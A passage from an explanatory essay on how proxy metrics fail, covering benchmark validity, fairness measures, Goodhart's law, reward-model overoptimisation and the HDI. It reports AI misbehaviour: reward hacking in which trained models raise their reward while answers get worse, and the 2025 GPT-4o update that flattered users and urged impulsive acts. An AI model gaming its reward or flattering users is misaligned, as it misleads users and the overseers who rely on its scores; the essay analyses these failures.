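They derive a condition for when to leave a piece of information out. In the simplest case, Y is the true outcome, Y′ is the proxy, X is what the model already uses and Z is the new information. The model will do better on the true outcome without Z if, on average,

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

In words, among people who are alike on X, more of Z goes with more arrests but less crime, or with fewer arrests but more crime. Developers can calculate the relationship between Z and arrests from their data. They can't observe all crime, so they usually have to assume how it relates to Z. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate future offences in their own test on real arrest records. The fault can therefore be repaired in principle, but the repair may depend on a theory that nobody can check.

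### Benchmarks for AI models

Benchmarks raise the same problem, because developers report a model's score as a measure of "reasoning" or "safety". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

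These figures describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never discuss validity. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But some of its examples show how a score can mislead. Problems from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

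Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems that many developers adopted. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. The score is harder to interpret as a measure of logical reasoning, because the questions also test reading and arithmetic, and models may have seen the answers in training. A benchmark's makers can often improve its validity just by claiming less for it, which is honest but doesn't help a reader who wants to know about reasoning in general.

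Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks that were unsuitable for comparison, and used a rank correlation to measure how similarly the other 48 ranked the models. The correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

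Psychologists normally test convergent validity by comparing a new test with an established one. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way, so Desai and colleagues compared each benchmark with all the others said to measure the same thing. If several benchmarks measure bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the rest. To test discriminant validity, they checked whether rankings on a bias benchmark agreed less with rankings on benchmarks for other things, such as reasoning, than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

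A widely used bias benchmark called BBQ failed this comparison. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it assumes men are stronger or because it is bad at working out what follows from a passage. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a company could appear to have made its model less biased when it had only made it better at reasoning.

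The difference is modest, and it has more than one possible cause. Many of the bias benchmarks agreed poorly with one another, which limited how closely BBQ could agree with them as a group. Stronger models also tend to do better on most tests, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores with standard statistical methods are often proxies for model size. By contrast with BBQ, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, agreed much more closely with other benchmarks of its kind than with any of the capability benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared it with.

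Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or answers scored by another language model, also tended to rank models alike. Format predicted this similarity better than the concept the benchmarks were labelled as measuring did. BBQ's gender questions ranked models more like its race questions than like other benchmarks' gender questions.

Low agreement between measures does not always mean poor measurement. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, so babies may rank differently on each one. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may be similar, since what counts as safe depends on the task, the user and the standard applied. If so, weak correlations between safety benchmarks may reflect the nature of safety rather than a fault in the tests.

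### When people disagree about what to measure

Fairness is even harder to measure, because people disagree about what it is. US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10, to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as high risk, and less likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that it was fair because Black and white defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend.

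Both sides could be right about the numbers. In a hypothetical example, 60 of the 100 people in one group will be rearrested, and 20 of the 100 in another. A score flags three-quarters of the people who will be rearrested in each group, and three-quarters of the people it flags in each group are rearrested. In the first group, it flags 45 people correctly and 15 wrongly, so 15 of the 40 people who would not be rearrested get a false alarm, or 37.5%. In the second, it flags 15 people correctly and 5 wrongly, so only 5 of the 80 get a false alarm, or about 6%. When groups have different rates of rearrest, no score can have both equal error rates and the same meaning for each group unless it predicts perfectly.

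Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides were measuring different ideas of fairness, so the dispute was about values. More data could settle it only if the sides had agreed on what fairness required and differed about how to measure it. Presenting the choice between these ideas as technical also makes it harder for defendants to take part. The rule that a system should treat similar people similarly has the same problem, since people have to decide which similarities matter before they can measure them.

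Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way to state the disagreement. They ask evaluators to specify the benefit or harm at stake, the factors that can justify unequal treatment, and the factors that should make no difference. A system is fair if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d).

Here b is the benefit or harm, d is a person's level on the factors that justify a difference, and s and s′ are two groups that differ only in ways that should not matter. The formula requires people with the same d to have the same chance of each outcome, whichever group they belong to.

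In the health-care case, b is a place in the programme and the groups are Black and white patients. The original algorithm was unfair if d is illness, but the case against it is much weaker if d is expected cost, because patients with the same predicted cost got the same score. Truong and colleagues say that their framework does not resolve disagreements about these choices, but it does make people state them so that others can object.

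Validation can still find faults that matter to both sides. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides used rearrest to measure reoffending, so they missed people who committed crimes without being caught and counted people who were wrongly arrested. Correcting these errors would improve either measure of fairness but would not show which one a court should adopt. The health-care case was easier because most people would agree that sicker patients need more help. But the programme existed partly to save money, and the new index still gave some weight to cost. Researchers can work out how different weights change who gets a place, but the health system has to decide how much weight saving money should get.

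## The view that the damage comes from optimising

Many economists and AI researchers think an incomplete metric does little harm as long as people use it only for description. The harm starts when somebody tries to raise the metric, because they can often do so by giving up things it leaves out. On this view, Facebook could have counted long comments for years without hurting anyone, but it did damage when it used them to rank posts, because this gave publishers and political parties a reason to provoke long comments.

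### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The idea is usually named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that around 1970 the Bank found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. This suggested that the Bank could control money growth through interest rates alone, and became one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes deposits that pay interest. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high rates on large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it.

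The relationship held up for narrow money, which the Bank was not relying on. Goodhart also noticed that in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, the relationship almost always broke down worst for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its guide. In 1975, in what he calls a "jocular footnote", he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern reworded and popularised this in the 1990s as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's claim was narrower. It concerned a relationship that failed when a government relied on it, and the Bank was not trying to make the money supply as large as possible.

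The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. *Campbell's Law* describes his example of judging a police force by the share of crimes it solves. Officers may put off recording a complaint until they have solved the case, or offer a plea bargain to a suspect who confesses to crimes that somebody else committed. The policing then gets worse along with the statistic, an effect that Goodhart's footnote doesn't cover.

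### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can diverge under optimisation pressure. They say their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

In the regressional case, the score is quality plus luck, so the hospital at the top of a league table is probably both good and lucky. If quality and luck follow bell curves with the same spread, a hospital that scores 10 points above average has an expected quality only 5 points above average. This happens with any imperfect metric, even if nobody cheats. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this case as seemingly the easiest of the four to deal with, because a statistician can discount extreme scores in advance.

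In the extremal case, a relationship holds over the usual range and fails outside it. Among posts with up to a hundred comments, more comments might mean a better conversation, but a post with ten thousand might just be a fight. A feed that ranks by comments would still show that post first.

In the causal case, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Suppose a feed's designers see that people comment more on posts they enjoy, so they add a prompt asking everyone to comment. The number of comments goes up, but the posts are no better, and the number of comments is now a weaker sign of which posts people enjoy.

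In the adversarial case, other people with their own aims respond to the metric. For example, sellers buy fake reviews to move up a shop's rankings.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional case does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection matters for the view that optimising causes the damage. In the regressional case, luck makes the top of a league table look better than it is, but choosing the top hospital is still better than choosing at random. The other three mechanisms can make a choice based on the metric worse than one made without it.

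The hospital algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost is hard for this view to explain. Patients weren't trying to run up bills, and nobody was using the model to push costs higher, yet it passed over sicker Black patients. Manheim and Garrabrant treat any cut-off on a metric as a form of selection pressure, so they could count this as optimising. But the algorithm also understated Black patients' illness at scores well below the cut-off. Switching to a better proxy removed most of the bias, which applying less selection pressure to the old one would not have done.

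### A model with two qualities

A small model shows how the damage can arise even when the metric is accurate. A school has 100 hours to divide between arithmetic, which an exam measures, and art, which nobody measures. If it spends *a* hours on arithmetic and *b* on art, the exam score is √a and the true value of the teaching is √a + √b. Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a subject does less good than the one before.

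| Hours of arithmetic | Hours of art | Exam score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When arithmetic and art get 50 hours each, the exam score leaves out half the value of the teaching, but the omission harms no one. A school that starts with 10 hours of arithmetic even benefits at first from trying to raise the score. Past 50 hours of arithmetic, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Moving the last hour from art to arithmetic adds 0.05 to the exam score and removes a full point of value from art.

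Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The theorem says that for any level of utility u, however low:

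if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising the objective brings utility down to u or below.

This holds exactly when, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute, plus some technical conditions, guarantee this.

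Their example is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed starts with posts in chronological or random order, which is good for diversity and well-being. The designers then optimise two of the four attributes. Whichever two they pick, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

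The theorem depends heavily on how far the omitted attribute can fall. Art lessons cannot fall below zero hours, so the school's total never drops below 10. Trust in a news source or a community's safety may be able to fall much further. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises to the limit, and does not establish how much optimising is safe short of that. Most companies stop or change course first, so the result is more useful as a warning about fixed objectives than as a forecast.

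Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work. If the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the objective so that it covers whichever attributes currently do the most good for the resources they use. In the school, this would mean rewarding arithmetic until both subjects had 50 hours, and then stopping. Updating works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, at least in the model.

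These remedies still require somebody to know the state of the omitted attributes, or to stop the machine from affecting them. Facebook made an update of this kind when it cut the points for angry reactions, but took more than two years to reduce them to zero.

### Optimising a learned reward

Chatbot developers face a version of this problem because they often can't write down what makes an answer good. Instead, they ask people which of two answers is better and train a model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

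In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how the true quality of answers changes as developers push the reward higher. They suggest, for example, that if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation also appears when developers train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

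*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple numerical example. A model can produce three answers, and the reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | How often the model produces it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use the reward looks sensible, because it ranks A above B and C rarely comes up. Suppose the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With one answer, the average quality is 0.74. With four it rises to 0.84, because at least one is usually an A. With a hundred it drops to 0.47, because 87% of the time at least one is a C, which always gets the highest reward.

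Optimising a flawed reward does not always do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or changes direction exactly once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm when a system picks the best of many, because the same answer still ranks first. The harm depends on whether the reward's errors favour the answers that optimisation will find.

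Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse this mathematically by treating the metric as the goal plus an error. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving as people select for higher scores, even though the metric becomes almost useless for telling the top cases apart. They call this the benign case. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors. In one example the goal falls to its minimum, though they built that example so that large errors tend to go with low values of the goal.

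*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can find out in advance which kind of error a real metric has, because that would require a mathematical statement of the true goal. It concludes that developers should limit optimisation on principle. This seems too pessimistic for tasks where people can check a sample of the results, provided they do so early. A few Facebook posts, for example, had scores of up to a billion, which was a fairly clear sign that something odd was happening among the highest-scoring posts.

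*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that got worse soon after training on legal reasoning began. On 84 test cases, its accuracy fell from 50% after 15 of a planned 476 training steps to 33% after 45, while the reward rose. On a larger set of 320 cases, the full training run turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4. The trained model's answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. This is one model with one reward, so it is little guide to how often training fails this badly. But a developer who watched only the reward would have thought this training was going well.

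*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about more capable systems. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But even a proxy with little information can improve on the current situation if people limit the agent's capabilities enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

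### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ran from 24 to 25 April, the problem was clear by the 27th, and the company began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

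OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought the ratings were informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

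The case fits the view that optimising does the damage, because OpenAI could have kept collecting the same ratings to spot bad answers. But the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so the case is not a clean test. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. Someone who blames poor measurement could also argue that the ratings had always measured agreement as well as helpfulness.

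OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. The company had tried it on a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences between answers and amount of use suggested that they liked it. These checks probably shared the weakness of the new reward signal, since someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up in training data may well do the same in a trial. The company's other automated tests also looked good, but none of its tests before release specifically tracked flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later said this was the wrong call. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

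### Whether more metrics solve the problem

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the metrics affect. As an example of using several metrics, they cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring, quality of work and client service. They don't report whether the lawyers' work improved.

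Their evidence for listening to people is stronger. In the 2000s, English hospitals had a target for how long emergency patients waited. Some cancelled operations to free up staff for the emergency department, made patients wait in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Thomas (2019) adds in an earlier post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, that most teachers could surely have predicted what would happen when officials judged them mainly by their pupils' test scores.

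OpenAI already had several metrics and some qualitative accounts, so having both is not enough. Somebody also has to be willing to delay a release because a few testers feel that something is wrong with it.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) explains why adding metrics often helps. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and physical education count for 0%. Even a rough measure, such as hours of art lessons, reduces the pressure to drop art altogether. Adding a third subject to the two-quality model shows the same benefit. If the school divides its 100 hours among three subjects with the same square-root returns, rewarding one subject produces a total value of 10, rewarding two produces 14.1, and rewarding all three produces 17.3. Each new metric brings hours to one more subject, but any subject still unmeasured gets none.

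*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of evaluation signals must under-invest in the qualities those signals omit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies whether an objective omits one attribute or ninety. Adding metrics therefore reduces the problem if the remaining omissions can do only limited harm, but doesn't solve it if a single omitted attribute, such as safety, can fall a long way.

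Multiple metrics also help less when they share a weakness. Manheim notes that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing about cheating and takes up more lesson time. Majka and El-Mhamdi hope that combining several proxies could cancel out some of the proxies' errors, but leave the question for future work. This seems plausible for independent errors, but not for a bias like the one towards agreeable answers, which could affect every signal from users. An added metric can even do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that giving a small reward for a means can lead an agent to settle for the means and never pursue the end. A feed that rewards comments because they can lead to friendships could have this problem.

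Manheim suggests several other defences, most of which have drawbacks. Keeping a metric secret, choosing it after the work is done or randomising its weights makes it harder to game, but people may find this unfair. X did the opposite when it published its weights, so anyone seeking a larger audience could see what to aim for. Managers can also reward people for reaching a fixed standard instead of the highest possible score, so that salespeople who have met their target have less reason to pester customers. But a limit can become a target. After regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule them as close to the cap as possible.

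Manheim's most cautious suggestion is to use a number only as a warning to investigate, as a driver uses a strange noise from the engine. This descriptive use, which is supposed to be harmless, may not last. British schools introduced a phonics check for six-year-olds that researchers had developed to find children at risk of struggling with reading, but officials soon used it to judge teachers and schools.

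Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining several metrics into a single score. A law firm can keep the metrics separate when it discusses a lawyer's year, but it still has to settle on one bonus, so somebody has to decide how much mentoring makes up for poor client service. A feed has the same problem because it has to put one post above another.

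## The view that different values do not fit on one scale

Some philosophers doubt that there is a correct answer to how much mentoring makes up for poor client service, even for a law firm that measures both perfectly. They think the two are good in different ways, so if one lawyer is a better mentor and another serves clients better, it can be true that neither is better overall and that they aren't equal either. A league table would then show an order that doesn't exist. A better proxy or less pressure to optimise wouldn't fix this.

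### Where the order comes from

Suppose a feed's designers score three posts out of 10 for how informative and how enjoyable they are, and suppose the scores are accurate. The last three columns show the weighted totals, with the weight on informativeness first:

| Post | Informative | Enjoyable | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
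| C | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

With equal weights, all three posts tie. Giving informativeness a weight of 0.6 ranks them A, B, C, and reversing the weights ranks them C, B, A. No post beats another on both criteria, so the order depends entirely on the weights. Equal weights are not neutral either, because the designers could multiply the two scores instead of adding them. That would put B first with 42.25, followed by A with 36 and C with 30.

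The scores alone support only a weaker kind of ranking, called a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. It puts one post above another if the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. It leaves A, B and C unranked relative to each other, but would put a fourth post that scored 8 and 3 below A. Anyone who cares about both criteria can reject that post in favor of A, whatever weights they use.

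### Incommensurable, incomparable or on a par

Two things are incommensurable when they "lack a common measure" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*), and incomparable when nobody can rank them. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. For example, someone may be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but have no unit for measuring how much better. Philosophers do not use the words consistently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists several rival definitions.

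The main argument that some options can't be ranked as better, worse or equal is the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, any improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it the better choice. But even with higher pay, the legal career doesn't seem better. So it seems that neither career is better than the other and that they aren't equal either.

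The posts show the same pattern. If A improves to 9.1 and 4.1, the partial order still doesn't put it above B. An equally weighted sum does, because A's total rises from 6.5 to 6.6.

Ruth Chang concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable at all, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. One small step in the series surely can't make two artists incomparable when they were comparable before, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo.

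In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think vagueness explains the career example too. On their view, one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Others think there is a definite answer that people don't know.

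If the third group is right, a better measure could in principle reveal the true order, and this view would be the same as the one that blames poor measurement. On the other two accounts, parity and vagueness, more facts about the careers would not help. A ranking's designer doesn't need to decide between those two, because on either one a gap between 6.5 and 6.6 is more precise than the comparison it represents.

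The argument still allows many comparisons between things with different values. Music and sculpture are very different, but nobody hesitates to rank Mozart above a bad sculptor. Ranking is difficult mostly when each option is good in its own way. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that some comparisons also have no practical point, and calls a comprehensive ranking of all works of art "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that people sometimes do need to compare such things. For example, a museum with money for only one painting has to compare the candidates.

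### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990, to show that there is more to a country's development than income. It converts life expectancy, schooling and national income per person into scores between 0 and 1. Until 2010 it took the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean of the three. It then switched to the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product:

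HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the formula for Benin, which scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, giving an index of 0.515. This is slightly lower than the 0.525 the old formula would have given, because Benin's three scores are uneven.

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, explained why UNDP switched to a geometric mean. Under the old formula, a gain of 0.1 in the income score always made up for a loss of 0.1 in health, however unhealthy a country already was. They argued that people need a basic level of each, since access to education means little to someone who is starving. The geometric mean also gives the same ranking when one component is rescaled, because doubling every country's health score, for example, would multiply every index by the same amount.

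In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged under the new formula if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was about $9,000 a year in the richest countries, $5.51 in Liberia and $0.51 in Zimbabwe, where any larger increase in income would have raised the index despite the shorter lives.

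These figures follow from the formula. If a country has income y and life expectancy L, the 2010 index values a year of life at about

y × ln(y / 163) / (L − 20).

The income scale started at $163 and the life expectancy scale at 20 years. Zimbabwe's income was barely above $163, so its income score was close to zero and a few extra cents raised it by a large proportion. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so those few cents could offset the loss of a year of life. With the old arithmetic mean and the same scales, a year would have been worth about 10% of income in every country, or roughly $18 in Zimbabwe.

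Zimbabwe was an extreme case. UNDP now uses a minimum income of $100, and by the same method its figures for Benin imply that a year of life is worth about $340, or 9% of income. The scale has a different problem at the top, where UNDP ignores income above $75,000 per person. Nine countries exceeded that level in 2023, and for them no amount of extra income can make up for even a slightly shorter life in UNDP's calculation.

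UNDP had already answered an earlier version of the criticism. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, argued that the index measures capabilities, meaning the kinds of life open to people, and that its trade-offs show only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries, not what a life is worth. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could hardly call the new ones irrelevant. Ravallion seems right, because a government that tried to raise its index would be acting on the trade-offs, whatever UNDP called them.

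Ravallion recommended a different formula, the Chakravarty index, rather than rejecting the idea that health and income could share a scale. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that this index has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produces less sensible rankings. The paper then shows how to build an index without the assumptions behind either problem. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a formula can contain weights its makers would not defend, but weaker evidence that no acceptable formula exists.

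### Whether choices already imply weights

Ravallion's calculation also suggests the main reply to this view. People who refuse to price a year of life still decide how much to spend on hospitals, and their decisions imply a price. Stating the weights is more honest than leaving them implicit, because others can then object to a figure like 51 cents.

This reply is strong for institutions that make the same kind of decision many times. Suppose a health service pays $50,000 to gain a patient one year of life on one ward, and refuses to pay $10,000 for a year on another. It could gain more years for the same money by moving some of it to the second ward. Its managers may have a reason for the difference, such as a duty to patients already in their care, but they would have to notice the difference before they could explain it.

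The reply is too strong, because consistent choices don't always imply *fixed* weights. Someone might choose A over B one day and C over B the next. In a weighted sum, the first choice requires a weight above 0.5 on informativeness and the second a weight below 0.5. But this person may like posts that are outstanding at something, and a rule that ranks posts by the higher of their two scores would fit both choices.

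A single choice reveals even less, since someone can choose the clarinet without thinking it better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers on one scale can represent a person's preferences, including those between gambles, if the preferences satisfy four conditions. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who thinks two careers are on a par rejects that condition, so the theorem can't be used to show that they are wrong.

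Without completeness, someone who may choose freely between unranked options can make a series of permissible swaps and end up with something worse than they started with. They could swap post A, with scores of 9 and 4, for B, and later swap B for a post with scores of 8.9 and 3.9, which is worse than A on both criteria. Broome answers that choosing B over A also means rejecting anything worse than A, so this person should stick with B unless they are willing to disown the earlier choice. Chang says that people can commit themselves to one of two options on a par and so give themselves a new reason to stay with it. Both answers depend on the person remembering what they chose, so a ranking system that handles each request separately would have to keep a record of past choices.

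### Whether one reward can express any goal

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2021 and 2022 about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception and language. They held that this reward, a single number, could represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

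Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should receive a list of rewards, one for each objective. They objected, among other things, that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose B scored 6 on both criteria instead of 6.5. With equal weights, B would total 6, while A and C would each total 6.5. Any other weights would raise either A or C above 6.5 and leave B at 6, so B could never come first, even though neither A nor C beats it on both criteria. Ranking posts by their lower score would put B first and still use a single number, so the example is an objection to weighted sums, not to single numbers in general.

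They also point to lexicographic preferences, which work like alphabetical order. Someone who puts safety first compares options on safety, and looks at speed only to break ties. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the total (11 × safety) + speed reproduces this order exactly, but it no longer matches the person's preferences when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who puts safety first would refuse a 0.1% chance of losing a point of safety in return for one more point of speed. An agent maximising the average total would accept, because the risk to safety lowers that average by only 0.011 while the extra speed raises it by 1.

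Vamplew and colleagues' most practical argument is that an agent given separate scores for, say, safety and speed can learn about both and adapt quickly when someone changes their weights. An agent that has only ever received a combined total cannot tell how much of it came from each. They also argue that maximising a single number makes unsafe behaviour by very capable AI more likely. Separate scores may reduce this risk, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes would still be a concern if the scores left out something important.

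Later work has made the disagreement more exact. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews two theorems. The first, which Abel and others proved in 2021, shows that some divisions of behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's current situation, not its history.

Suppose a robot patrols two corridors in turn, and its owner wants it to keep to the same side in both. Left–left and right–right are acceptable, and the two mixed routes are not. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ those in the second. The acceptable routes earn l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂, and the mixed ones earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. The two acceptable routes together earn the same total as the two mixed ones, so they can't each earn more than both mixed routes. But a single reward can express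 the goal if the robot's record of its situation includes which side it took last.

The second theorem, proved by Bowling and others in 2023, is that a single reward can represent a preference between ways of behaving if and only if the preference meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth about how outcomes combine over time. This largely settles the mathematics, given the theorem's assumptions about how rewards and preferences connect, but it can't settle whether people's goals ought to meet the conditions.

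In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the condition that rules out putting safety absolutely first. They identify a simple case in which preferences need a two-part reward, where the second part only breaks ties in the first. Having several goals does not by itself require such a reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is otherwise critical of single rewards, but it accepts that a fixed formula can combine several drives and that weights which vary with circumstances can become part of the agent's description of its situation.

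In practice, developers usually combine different values into one number. According to *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main methods for handling several rewards still build a single objective from them. A single objective can undo the priorities it was meant to preserve. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose scientific ideas, scores each idea on five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore earns 5 points, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary criteria earns 7.

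### Outputs that avoid a single order

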